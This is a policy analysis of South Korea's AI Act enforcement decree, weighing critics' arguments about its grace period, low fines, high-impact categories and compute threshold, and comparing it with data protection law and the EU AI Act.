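In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an IAPP opinion piece on the September draft, privacy lawyer Min (2025) argues that MSIT weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. According to ministry documents he quotes, the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also objects that the government added no high-impact fields to those in the Act, and that it set the threshold for high-performance AI at ten times the EU's comparable figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

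Min overstates some of this. He calls the grace period "multi-year", but MSIT had not fixed its length at the time and later promised only a minimum of one year. Declining to add fields in the first decree is also fairly normal caution, and the government can still add them. His point about the size of the fine is stronger, because a large technology company would barely notice 30 million won, and for most breaches it would be fined only after disobeying an order.

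Min expects meaningful oversight to come from data protection law instead, and the fines there are much larger. In August 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 134.8 billion won over a data breach. But data protection law covers only personal data, so it would not help much against an unlabeled video of an invented event or a self-driving car with a poor risk management plan.

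Civil society groups object that the Act would do too little for the people AI may harm even if there were no grace period. According to Seungmin Lee, the national human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably lead to gaps and loopholes. Human rights lawyers said that the Act does not protect individuals from fraud or impersonation with AI. Lee's example is Grok, the American company xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones.

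She writes that the Act would only require a watermark on such an image and fine xAI up to 30 million won if the label was missing. On Shin & Kim's reading, even this overstates the penalty, because a missing label leads first to a corrective order. Other Korean laws give the victim some protection by punishing the people who make sexual deepfakes, but the victim may also want the company to change its product.

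For most breaches, a company that makes an honest mistake could avoid a fine even without the grace period by obeying the corrective order, so the grace period matters less to it than those arguing over fines suggest. The company does gain freedom from investigations, which is valuable to a small start-up. The exemption harms people like the rejected job applicant, whose complaint might otherwise have led MSIT to demand the tool's records. MSIT could have limited the exemption to small companies, as Hwang proposed, and kept its power to investigate large ones.

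Seungmin Lee recommends a phased timetable with higher penalties instead of an extension. She points to the EU, which set separate dates for different parts of its AI Act and allows fines of up to 35 million euros, or more for the largest companies. The EU has since postponed some of those dates, so a phased timetable does not guarantee that rules take effect on time. Phasing would still let MSIT enforce clear duties, such as notice and labeling, before the disputed parts of the high-impact AI rules. MSIT could do this through its own enforcement policy from January 2027, but only the Assembly can raise the maximum fine.
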